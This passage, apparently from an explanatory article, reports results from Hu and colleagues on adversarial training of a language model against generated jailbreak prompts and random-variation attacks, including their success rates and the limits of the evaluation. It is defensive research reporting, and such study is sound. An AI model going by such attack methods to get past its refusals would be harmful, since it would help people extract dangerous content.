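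The distributional training in the table tries to address both weaknesses by applying CAT to the generated prompts. Training on those prompts without perturbations reduced their success rate to 23%, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request still worked 88% of the time. When training also included perturbations, that attack never succeeded. More varied training prompts also helped, as increasing the number per harmful request from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of generated prompts from 54% to 22%.

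The test favours this method, because the generated attacks came from the same kind of diffusion model that supplied its training prompts. The requests came from a different dataset, so the model hadn't simply memorised them. But Hu and colleagues haven't shown that the model would resist natural prompts from another source equally well, and at least one of their attacks still succeeded on 36% of the requests.
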